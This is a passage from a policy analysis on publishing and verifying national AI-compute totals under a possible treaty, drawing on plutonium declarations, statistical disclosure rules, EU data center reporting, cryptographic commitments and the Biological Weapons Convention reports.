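| Domestic companies' chips installed abroad | Not counted | 0.9 |
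| Domestic companies' chips in storage | Not counted | 0.3 |
| National compute total | 3.4 | 4.2 |

With a cap of 4 million, the state complies with the treaty under only one of the two rules. If two parties used different rules, some data centers would appear in both totals and some in neither.

Governments have already faced this problem with plutonium. Nine countries have published annual figures for their civilian stocks under voluntary guidelines, and the IAEA circulates these figures in its INFCIRC/549 documents. Japan's figures show why location and ownership both matter. At the end of 2024, Japan owned 44.4 tonnes but had only 8.6 tonnes at home, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). About 21.7 tonnes were in Britain and 14.1 in France.

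Some countries report both the foreign plutonium they hold and their own plutonium held abroad, so readers can check one country's declaration against another's. France declared 14.45 tonnes of foreign plutonium, slightly more than the 14.1 tonnes Japan declared it had there. If Japan had declared 16 tonnes, at least one of the two declarations would have been wrong. Germany doesn't report the plutonium it owns abroad, so outsiders can only estimate the amount, at less than a tonne.

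An AI treaty could likewise count chips by location and add two lines, one for foreign-owned chips in the country and one for its companies' chips abroad. The second line matters more in a two-party treaty than it does for plutonium, because no other state would declare an American or Chinese data center in a country outside the treaty. A company could therefore escape the cap by building there unless its own government listed the data center.

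### What a total can show

If the definition stays constant, successive totals show how fast a country is adding compute. If the treaty has a cap, the latest total also shows whether the state claims to be under it. Outsiders can sometimes prove that claim false, because the compute at the sites they know about is a minimum for the true total. Epoch AI's estimates for four American sites (Colossus 2, Abilene, New Carlisle and Omaha) add up to 3.5 million H100-equivalents, so an American declaration of 2 million would be very hard to believe. A declaration of 10 million might also be too low, but the estimates for these four sites could not prove it.

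The total doesn't show what the chips are being used for. MIIT's June figure is about 2.2 million H100-equivalents at 16-bit speeds. One percent of that capacity, running at 40 percent utilization, could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in 32 hours. A country could therefore cut its total by a tenth and still use a small part of the remainder for a run that the MIRI draft would ban. New START's totals were less ambiguous because a deployed missile has only one purpose.

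A total also doesn't show how a country's capacity is distributed. Two million H100-equivalents in ten connected campuses are much more useful for a huge training run than the same number in 5,000 scattered rooms.

The United States has no official equivalent of the Chinese figure. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) attributes this to private companies owning most of the infrastructure and measuring it by different standards. Estimates from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI and other policy analysts put the American share of world capacity at roughly 50 to 75 percent, or one to three times the capacity of all other countries combined.

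The headline's factor of 6,000 shows how comparing totals from different sources can mislead. The Star compared MIIT's total with the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, while conceding that the two are not directly comparable. The ranking covers individual machines, many of which do scientific work, and commentators often consider it an underestimate. The two sources mostly counted different things, so a reader who took the ratio at face value would wrongly conclude that China had hidden nearly all of its compute.

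Power capacity is not a safe substitute for compute figures either. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology news site, reports that the EU's data centers had a capacity of 12 gigawatts in 2025. At Epoch AI's rates for AI sites, that would be between 6 and 15 million H100-equivalents, but many of those data centers store files and run company websites, so the real figure must be far lower.

### How quickly a total goes out of date

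New START's six-month interval was short enough for missiles, but AI capacity changes much faster. The shortfall in this table is the gap between the latest total and the one from six months earlier, as a share of the latest:

shortfall = 1 − (old total ÷ new total)

| Date | MIIT total (EFLOPS) | Millions of H100-equivalents | Rise in six months | Shortfall of the previous total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
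| End of June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 | | |
| End of December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 | 102% | 50% |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 | 37% | 27% |

Someone who relied on the December figure at the end of June 2026 would have undercounted by about 600,000 H100-equivalents. Even at the slower of the two growth rates, a state at three-quarters of its cap in one report could be over it by the next.

A delay before publication makes this worse. If the parties copied START I's three months, the newest public total would be nine months old by the time its successor appeared. If compute grew at its early 2026 pace, that total would then be about 38 percent too low. MIIT, by contrast, has recently published a total every quarter, and it announced those for December and March about three weeks after the dates they covered. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882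 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the March total. With quarterly figures, the shortfall in the first half of 2026 was only 14 to 16 percent.

Growth may slow. China's new five-year plan aims for 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, which implies growth of about 40 percent a year from mid-2026. At that rate, a six-month-old total would be 15 percent too low. The parties could review the interval every year or two instead of fixing it for the life of the treaty.

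### How readers can extract details from a total

New START's totals let analysts work out figures that the totals did not list separately. The first American total was 882 deployed missiles and bombers. Kristensen explained in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* that analysts already knew this included 450 land-based missiles and 288 submarine missiles, so the other 144 had to be bombers.

The same subtraction would work on a national compute total. If researchers could map every commercial data center, subtracting those sites' capacity from the total would leave roughly the government's secret capacity. For now they have mapped less than half of the world's capacity, so the remainder would consist mostly of ordinary sites they haven't reached. As their maps improve, the remainder will get closer to the secret capacity.

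Subtracting one national total from a later one can also reveal the size of a new site. Suppose a small country declares 150,000 H100-equivalents in June and 640,000 in December, and satellite images show that one large campus opened in between. If the country's other sites normally add 10,000 to 30,000 in six months, the campus has about 460,000 to 480,000. This is much more precise than an estimate from cooling equipment, which can easily be off by 40 percent. The method works badly in a large country because many sites open at once. MIIT's total rose by about 306,000 H100-equivalents between March and June 2026, and a campus the size of Horinger would have accounted for only about a quarter of that.

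Regional figures make it easier to infer withheld figures by subtraction. The Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports 284 data centers and 65.51 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of 2025, or about 4 percent of the national total if the province measures computing power as MIIT does. If every province but one published its figure, readers could subtract the others from the national total to find the missing one. A treaty would therefore have to limit, or at least take account of, what provinces and ministries publish as well as what the national government publishes.

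The ratio of two totals can also be revealing. Kristensen compared Russia's warhead and missile totals and found support for an old suspicion that Russia loads its missiles with as many warheads as they can carry. If a state published both its computing capacity and the power its AI sites use, readers could work out how efficient its chips were. By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt as Horinger. American officials could infer from a rise in China's national ratio that better chips were getting through their export controls.

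#### The p-percent rule

Statistical offices have long faced a similar problem with company data. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide for official statisticians, recommends a test called the p-percent rule. Let X be the total, x₁ the largest holding in it and x₂ the second largest. The total is unsafe to publish if

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ 100) × x₁

A national total is unsafe to publish when all holders other than the two largest together have less than p percent as many chips as the largest. The test is based on the second-largest holder because it can make the closest estimate of the largest holder's count. It can subtract its own chips from the total, which overstates that count only by the number of chips the other holders have.

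Suppose three companies own all of a country's AI chips, with 5.0, 3.0 and 0.4 million H100-equivalents, for a total of 8.4 million. If p is 10, the remainder after the two largest companies must be at least 0.5 million. It is 0.4 million, so the total fails the test. The second company can subtract its own 3.0 million from the total and learn that the largest company has at most 5.4 million, which is 8 percent above the true figure. A reader who owned no chips would learn only that no company had more than 8.4 million.

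The test assumes that the second company knows nothing about the small holders. If it can estimate their combined stock to within q percent, the guide's formula uses p ÷ q instead of p ÷ 100. With satellite estimates accurate to within about 40 percent, the small holders would need 1.25 million between them for the total to pass, three times what they have. Better public maps of data centers therefore make national totals riskier to publish.

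Before applying the rule, officials must combine each company's sites. Otherwise a country with one large operator might pass because that operator has many buildings. The guide also requires p to stay secret. Suppose the small holders had 0.6 million, so that the total was 8.6 million and passed. By subtracting its own compute, the second company could work out that its rival had at most 5.6 million, which is 12 percent above the true figure. If it also knew that p was 10, it would know that the small holders had at least a tenth as much as the largest company. It could then divide 5.6 million by 1.1 to lower the limit to 5.09 million, which is within 2 percent of the true figure. A treaty's text would normally be public, but the parties could put p in a confidential annex.

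Consent from the largest company can solve the problem more simply. In the first example, officials would then only have to protect the second company, and the total would pass because the remainder of 0.4 million is more than 10 percent of that company's 3.0 million. A treaty would probably need a clause on owners' consent anyway, so a government could begin by asking its largest cloud company.

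If only a joint compute total for the United States and China were published, each government could subtract its own figure to get the other's exactly. Everyone else would still not know how the total was split.

### Rounding, bands or delay

Statisticians often deal with an unsafe figure by leaving it out. A treaty can't do that with the number the public most wants, so it has to blur the number or hold it back for a while. The guide also gives a formula for how much blur is enough. The highest total consistent with what a state publishes must exceed the true one by at least

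(p ÷ 100) × x₁ − (X − x₁ − x₂)

For the three companies, this is 0.5 − 0.4, or 0.1 million. The table compares several ways of publishing their total of 8.4 million.

| What the state publishes | Most the largest company could have, as its rival sees it | Excess over the true 5.0 million |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total: 8.4 million | 5.4 million | 8% |
| To the nearest 0.1 million: 8.4 million | 5.45 million | 9% |
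| To the nearest 0.5 million: 8.5 million | 5.75 million | 15% |
| To the nearest million: 8 million | 5.5 million | 10% |
| Band: 5 to 10 million | 7.0 million | 40% |
| Exact total after a year | 5.4 million, a year ago | 8% of an old figure |

Rounding to the nearest million surprisingly protects the company less than rounding to the nearest half-million, because the true total of 8.4 million happens to be near the upper end of the range that rounds to 8 million. Officials would have to check each case rather than assume that a coarser figure is safer.

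Rounding also distorts growth. Rounded to the nearest half-million, China's last three mid-year and year-end totals would be 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 million H100-equivalents. Readers would see rises of 50 and 33 percent, but the rises in MIIT's figures are 102 and 37 percent. The same rounding could make a small country's whole stock appear as zero. Belgium avoids this problem in its plutonium report by describing some of its holdings as "not zero, but less than 50 kg".

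Wide bands hide the most about a country's total compute, and they can still show compliance if one band ends at the cap. But they show growth poorly, because a country could double its capacity within a band without any visible change, then cause alarm by adding a few thousand chips that moved it into the next band.

Delaying publication has the opposite weakness, because readers eventually get an accurate record of growth but can't tell whether the state is under the cap today. At present growth rates, delay protects a company's current plans fairly well. It does little to protect a new campus, which will probably still be there, at about the same size or larger, when the figures come out.

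For the United States and China, publishing a total every quarter, rounded to about the nearest half million, seems the best compromise. A national total doesn't reveal where to attack or how to build a model. The targeting risk is greater for a small country with nearly all its capacity in one place, because an enemy could learn from the total how much a single strike could destroy. Such a country could publish a range instead.

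### European aggregates

The EU already compiles public totals from confidential reports on individual data centers. Under the 2024 regulation, operators report the location, energy use, water use, floor area and server capacity of each site. The European Commission can see all the reports, while each member state sees those from its own territory. The public sees the number of data centers, their size distribution, and their total power, energy and water use, for each member state and for the EU as a whole. Server capacity isn't on the public list, so there is no public compute total for the EU.

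The EU's protection against subtraction is weak. The EU publishes averages by type or size of data center only if the category contains at least three data centers, but all three could belong to one company. The main totals have no such minimum. In a member state with two reporting operators, each could subtract its own power from the national figure and find the other's.

Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, found that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope proposed the clause that keeps individual reports secret, and that the Commission adopted it almost word for word. Ten legal scholars told them that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, including the bloc's obligations under an international treaty on environmental information. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to drop the clause, according to Joyner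 and Schmidt (2026), in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*. In response to the original investigation, the Commission said that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal.

Sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that officials feared operators would stop reporting if their data became public. Yet even with confidentiality, only 36 percent of eligible data centers, about 770, had reported by April 2026, and the Commission considered only 80 percent of the data reliable. A total from such a database covers only the operators who reported. A treaty party would need to require reporting by law, with penalties, before it could honestly declare a national total.

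The Commission has since become slightly more open. In September 2026 it announced public labels that grade individual data centers from A to G on how efficiently they use energy and water, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). The Parliament and the Council of member states then had two months to object. The first labels are due by August 2027. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) reports that sites serving defense and civil protection are exempt. The energy grade is based on a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use, so it does not indicate the site's size. InfoCom reports that the public scheme will leave out each site's total electricity consumption.

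### When governments stop reporting

The plutonium declarations are a longer-running example of governments voluntarily publishing national totals. Japan sent its first figures, for the end of 1996, in December 1997, according to the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies*. Most of the nine countries have continued for more than 25 years, even though nobody can enforce the commitment.

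China's last report gave 40.9 kg of separated plutonium at the end of 2016. By March 2026, it had submitted none of the next eight annual reports. The United States skipped its report for 2023, but its next one included some of the missing figures. Britain sent its 2023 report in September 2024, but the IAEA didn't put it online until June 2025, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Civilian plutonium declarations for 2023* (2025) notes. Until then, outsiders who checked the agency's website couldn't tell whether Britain had broken its promise to report or the IAEA just hadn't posted the report yet.

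Outdated figures matter less for plutonium than they would for computing. The declared world stock of plutonium grew by about 5 tonnes in 2024, a little over 1 percent, to 379 tonnes. If a year's figures are missing, readers still have a fairly good idea of the stock in most countries. By MIIT's count, China's AI capacity nearly tripled in the year to June 2026, so one missing annual total would leave readers with almost nothing useful.

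Published figures are also not always open to inspection. Only about 146 of the 379 tonnes are under international safeguards. Readers have to take some entries on trust, such as the 44.8 tonnes that the United States declared simply as "held elsewhere". The International Panel on Fissile Materials believes that most of this material is in weapon components.

An AI treaty could avoid some of these failures by requiring each state to publish its total by a fixed date, and by having the treaty's office announce the same day whether it had received that state's total. China currently publishes its AI capacity because growth is a national achievement, which gives officials a reason to count generously. Under a cap, both Chinese and American officials would have a reason to count narrowly or to stop publishing.

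## Making the public figures believable without opening the confidential record

If the list of sites is confidential, a citizen who reads that her country has 300,000 AI chips can't check the figure by adding up the chips at each site. She has to trust whoever checked it. The parties can give her better grounds for trust in several ways, most of which need no new technology.

### Vouching for the total

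The simplest method is for both governments to publish both totals, as New START allowed. When the United States printed Russia's figure of 1,492 warheads beside its own, American officials could compare it with the full database, satellite images and the results of their own inspections. Each side had 18 inspections a year, according to Voice of the People, which briefs Americans on policy questions before asking their opinion. A figure published by the other government is more believable than one published only by the state that declared it, because the other government has this access and an interest in exposing a lie.

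A government can publish a rival's figure without vouching for it. It may privately doubt the number, or stay silent about a violation to protect a spy or save the treaty. An AI treaty could, for example, require each party to publish a signed statement every six months on how many of the other side's sites it had visited and whether it had an unresolved objection to the total. A party with doubts would then have to disclose them publicly or sign a false statement.

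People in other countries would still have reason to worry. The United States and China might each tolerate the other's breach of the cap, since both would get more chips. An official in India or Brazil couldn't rule this out by reading matching press releases from the two governments.

A technical body with staff from several countries could make the public totals more believable by certifying them. Its certificate should state separately that the listed chips were where the state said and that the body found no sign of unlisted ones. Inspectors can support the first claim by checking a sample of the listed chips. A search for unlisted chips depends on intelligence, factory records and some luck, so combining the claims would make the second look as reliable as the first. The body should also announce when it refuses a certificate, because otherwise few people would notice.

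Software probably can't replace this referee. *Smart treaties* (2025) examines proposals for agreements that a computer program would enforce automatically, and concludes that they would still need a trusted third party to arbitrate. An agreement on chips would need one because a program can't inspect a building.

Independent researchers can catch some official totals that are too low, but their estimates may become less independent once those totals are published. If they adjust their assumptions about chip types until their estimate matches the government's figure, the match is no longer evidence that the figure is correct. They could avoid this by publishing each estimate shortly before the official release.

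Another option is to release the site-by-site figures after, say, five years, so that anyone can add them up and compare the sum with the total published earlier. Officials who expect this have some reason not to invent the total. However, a state that lied would have five years to write a false list that matched. Delayed release is a real test only if the state had to lock in its list on the day it published the total, which can be done with cryptography.

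### Sealing the list

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) gives the two standard requirements for a cryptographic commitment. The commitment must be hiding, so that nobody can work out the secret value from the published code, and binding, so that the owner can't later reveal a different value that matches the code.

The usual tool is a hash function, the kind of program that also produces a model's fingerprint. Its codes are often 256 bits long. For an AI treaty the procedure might be:

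1. For each site, the state writes an entry, such as "site 3, 60,000 chips, 1 July", and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the hash function on the entry and the random number together, and publishes the code.
3. Inspectors choose a site.
4. The state shows them the entry and random number for that site only.
5. They run the same hash function. If the result matches the public code, they have the original entry.
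6. They compare the entry with the chips in the building.

The random number is necessary because chip counts are easy to guess. Without it, anyone could hash the same entry with every count up to a million until one matched the public code, which would take an ordinary laptop a few seconds.

The idea of using such codes in arms control goes back at least to a 2005 study by the US National Academies. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) applied it to limits on warhead numbers. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) designed a version for all of a country's sites, with North Korea in mind. The United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites, but North Korea could expect the Americans to keep the declaration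 as a list of targets if the talks collapsed.

Under their scheme, North Korea would publish one code for the entire list. A grid over the country, with lines one minute of latitude and longitude apart, has 151,200 points. Every point gets an entry, although only 100 to 200 are likely to contain anything to declare. A program hashes the entries, then hashes those codes in pairs, and repeats this until one code is left at the top. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. A diplomat could bring the top code to the talks on a piece of paper, and it would commit North Korea to every entry below it.

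To reveal one site's entry, the state gives inspectors the entry and the neighboring code at each of the tree's 18 levels. Inspectors use these to recalculate the top code and compare it with the published one. The 18 codes total only 576 bytes and reveal nothing about the other sites. An equally fine grid over a rectangle around China would have about 8 million points, which an ordinary computer could still process easily.

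The entries for empty points are useful when someone suspects a hidden site. The United States would send the coordinates, and North Korea would open the entry for that point. If the entry listed a site, inspectors would visit in due course. If it was empty, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection, and it couldn't add the site after the accusation because that would change the top code. Under an AI treaty, if researchers found a large data center that wasn't publicly listed, a state could use the same step to prove that the building had been on the confidential list before they found it.

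Each entry can have layers. Philippe and colleagues put a facility's type and status in an outer layer, along with a code for an inner layer that lists weapons and nuclear material. The state can open the outer layer well before the inner one. For a data center, the outer layer might give the district and owner, and the inner layer might give the number of chips.

The inspecting side supplies its own random number for each entry, which proves that the state made the commitment after receiving that number. If the state makes a new declaration every period, it signs each one and includes a code derived from the previous one, so it can't quietly revise an old declaration.

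The two sides would probably disagree about who picks the sites. The United States would gain more confidence from random choices, while North Korea might prefer to start with sites the Americans already knew about. The United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2025) suggests that a state without a treaty partner could let a public random number generator choose missile silos, then open them so satellites could see they were empty. This wouldn't work for chips, which satellites can't see.

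### Four sites and one total

The North Korean design prevents later changes to the list but doesn't connect it to a published total. Suppose a country has four data centers with 120,000, 80,000, 60,000 and 40,000 chips, and announces a total of 300,000. The public needs some assurance that the four sealed entries add up to that total.

One solution is to write sums into the tree. The first two sites share a node with the subtotal 200, and the other two share a node with the subtotal 100. Each node also has a code calculated from the numbers and codes directly below it. The state publishes the top node, which has the total, 300.

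To open the third site, the state shows inspectors its entry of 60. They also need the 40 at the fourth site and the subtotal of 200 for the other two to check the path to the top. They can then confirm that 60 + 40 = 100, that 100 + 200 = 300, and that the codes match, but they have also learned the exact size of a site they didn't visit. If they open the first site next, they learn the 80 as well, and after two visits they know the sizes of all four sites. This is harmless if the inspectors already have the confidential list, but not if they come from a third country.

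Pedersen commitments, named after the Danish cryptographer Torben Pedersen, avoid this leak because anyone can combine the codes without opening them. The code for a site with x chips is

code = g^x × h^r mod p

Here r is a random number that the state keeps secret, while g, h and p are public. "Mod p" means the remainder after division by p. When two codes are multiplied, their exponents add up:

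(g^x₁ × h^r₁) × (g^x₂ × h^r₂) = g^(x₁ + x₂) × h^(r₁ + r₂)

The product of all the site codes is therefore a code for the total. This toy version uses g = 3, h = 4 and p = 83, counts chips in tens of thousands, and is small enough to check on a computer's calculator.

| Site | Chips (secret) | Random number (secret) | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 70 |
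| 4 | 4 | 3 | 38 |
| All four | 30 | 26 | 21 |

The product of the four public codes is 731,500, which leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 83. The state opens the total by announcing the sums 30 and 26, and anyone can check that 3^30 × 4^26 also leaves a remainder of 21. The sealed entries must then add up to 300,000 chips, and the state hasn't opened any of them.

At the third site, the state gives inspectors the 6 and the 7. They calculate 3^6 × 4^7 = 11,943,936, which leaves a remainder of 70, the public code for that site. They can now count the chips there to check that there are 60,000. They learn only that the other three sites hold 240,000 chips in total, which they work out by subtraction.

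With numbers this small, the state could cheat by claiming that the third site had always had 140,000 chips, since 3^14 × 4^6 also leaves 70. It can find this alternative because 3^8 leaves 4, which lets it write h as a power of g. In a real system, p might have hundreds of digits, and the parties would choose g and h by a public procedure that gave nobody this shortcut. Secrecy doesn't depend on the size of the numbers in the same way, because for any chip count a reader might guess, some random number would produce the same public code. Even unlimited computing power couldn't recover the true count from the code.

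### Negative chips and rounded totals

A dishonest state could add a fifth entry for a site with minus 50,000 chips. The codes would then multiply to a valid code for 250,000, and the false total would go undetected until inspectors happened to choose the fifth entry. Each code therefore needs a proof that the number it encodes isn't negative. This "range proof" is a kind of zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without disclosing anything else.

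In one method, the state writes the chip count in binary, publishes a separate code for each digit, and proves that every digit is 0 or 1. It then shows that the digits, multiplied by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, combine into the site's original code. Ten digits can represent only whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, so the count cannot be negative. If the state counts in thousands, ten digits cover sites of up to about a million chips.

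Range proofs also help with rounding. Opening a Pedersen total discloses the exact national figure, which can expose the holdings of the largest company. The state could instead leave the total sealed and prove only that it lies between 250,000 and 350,000, or that it is below the treaty's cap. This may be the most useful thing cryptography can offer an AI treaty, because the public could check what it cares about most, whether the state is under the cap, while rival companies would learn very little.

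Perry goes further by requiring a state to prove that every change to its records follows the treaty's rules. Each warhead has a chain of sealed updates, and each update comes with a short proof, for instance that a journey took no longer than the treaty allows. If a blizzard delays a Russian train, Russia can't produce the usual proof, so it flags an exception and explains what happened. A chip's journey from factory to data center could follow the same pattern. The developers demonstrated a prototype for warheads to the US State Department in 2023.

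Opening one part of such a record can reveal other parts. If Russia learns that the latest update to an American warhead's record was for maintenance in Texas, it can infer that the warhead was already in Texas at the previous update, because maintenance doesn't move the warhead.

Neither government is likely to trust a hash function that the other designed. Perry proposes running an American function and a Russian one and joining the two codes, so that a cheat would have to break both to change an entry. China's own standard, SM3, could take the Russian function's place. Simple joining protects secrecy less well, since a weakness in either function might expose the entry. Philippe and colleagues point to more complex combinations that preserve each protection as long as one of the functions provides it. Hash functions eventually fail. Researchers made two different PDFs with the same code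 under SHA-1, an older function, so the parties should be ready to reseal their declarations with a new function.

### What the codes can't prove

Commitments prove that the record is consistent and that nobody has changed it since publication, but not that it is true or complete. If the country in the example had a fifth data center with 100,000 chips and left it out, every proof would pass and the total would still open to 300,000. If the third site really held 75,000 chips, someone would have to count them to find out.

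Perry accepts that the system depends on accurate data, and argues that states have their own reasons to keep it accurate. The United States and Russia each run a database of their warheads, and a government that kept a fake version alongside the real one might lose track of a weapon. Companies need to know where their chips are for their accounts and insurance. A government that compiled its declaration from company records would need many people's help to falsify it. The argument is weakest for a secret government site, whose chips may never appear in any company's books.

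Sealing the entries with public codes prevents a state from changing its declaration later. Without the codes, it could give inspectors one list and calculate the published total from another, or alter an entry an hour before they arrived. With them, inspectors can confirm publicly that the entry they checked belongs to the list behind the published total. Citizens still have to trust the inspectors' physical count, but they don't have to trust officials to add up the total, since they or a university group can check it.

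### The biological weapons reports

The Biological Weapons Convention is a useful test of whether publication reassures anyone, because it has reports but no inspectors. Since 1987 its members have filed annual reports, which now cover high-security laboratories, biodefense programs, unusual outbreaks and vaccine plants. Every member can read all of them, but according to the UN disarmament office's *CBM statistics* page (UNODA, 2024), outsiders can read a report only if the state that filed it consents.

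Most states choose to restrict their reports. *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) counts 104 reports for 2023, of which 31 were public. The United States and Belgium each filed a public version and a restricted one, which is very close to a two-tier declaration. Participation is rising. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 reports for 2023, rather than 104, and 113 for 2024. The convention has 189 members, and until 2021 no more than half had filed in any year.

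From May 2023 to January 2024, Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 specialists, 38 of them from or working with national delegations. They conclude that the reports haven't made a meaningful difference to confidence in compliance. Nobody formally checks whether a report is accurate. The convention's support office publishes statistics on who has filed, but lacks the staff and mandate to analyze the contents. States can write in any of six languages, and one interviewee recalled an estimate of about $1 million a year to translate everything, nearly half the convention's annual budget. Interviewees also thought states were unlikely to report anything incriminating. CBW Events adds that the forms are widely considered to contain too little information to judge compliance.

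The interviewees were insiders chosen for their expertise, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary citizens. Publicity may not be the cause of the convention's disappointing record either, since many reports are missing and none has ever been verified. Publishing unchecked declarations seems to achieve little, but publishing checked ones might achieve more.

Some of these problems would be easy to avoid. Several interviewees suspected that some governments didn't know their reports were restricted, and others may have made the choice long ago and never revisited it. An AI treaty could make publication the default for anything in the public tier and require states to renew any exception each year. It could also pay for a few analysts and let them send questions to governments.

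The first report is the hardest, because officials have to find out which laboratories and programs their country has. A first national count of chips would be similarly hard. But states that start reporting often continue. Of the 128 that had filed a first report by 2020, 88 filed in at least half of the following years. Japan has promoted a gradual approach in which newcomers begin with whichever forms they can complete.

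### What the opinion surveys measured

Surveys find strong public support for arms control but explain little about its causes. NTI's *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?*, from the week New START expired, reports a YouGov poll in which 91 percent of Americans supported capping the US and Russian arsenals. NTI, which campaigns against nuclear dangers, commissioned the poll with ReThink Media. In a representative survey, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found that Americans knew little about specific agreements, yet between 84 and 88 percent supported arms control talks with Russia and China. The support came from both parties.

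According to *Americans on Nuclear Weapons*, eight in ten favored extending New START. Before asking about an extension, Voice of the People told respondents about the treaty's "extensive verification systems" and yearly inspections. That briefing may have raised support, but pollsters can't tell whether it did without also asking a comparable group that hasn't heard about the inspections.

These surveys concern nuclear weapons, so they give no direct evidence on whether a published AI total would reassure Americans, let alone Chinese citizens. But high support combined with little knowledge suggests that few people read the figures themselves. Most of the public probably learns of a published total, if at all, through the journalists, legislators and specialists who read it.

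Researchers could test the effect for an AI treaty fairly cheaply. They could tell one randomly chosen group only that both countries had declared totals below the cap. Other groups would also hear that each country had approved the other's total, that an international body had inspected the sites, or that mathematicians had confirmed the sum of a sealed list. The researchers should then ask people whether they believe both countries are keeping the treaty. Asking whether they support it would be less informative, because support could hardly rise if it were already near 90 percent, as it is for nuclear limits.

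If about half the first group believed the public figure, each group would need around 1,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference. The sealed list may well do worst because few people would understand it, even though it is the only one of these assurances they could check from home.
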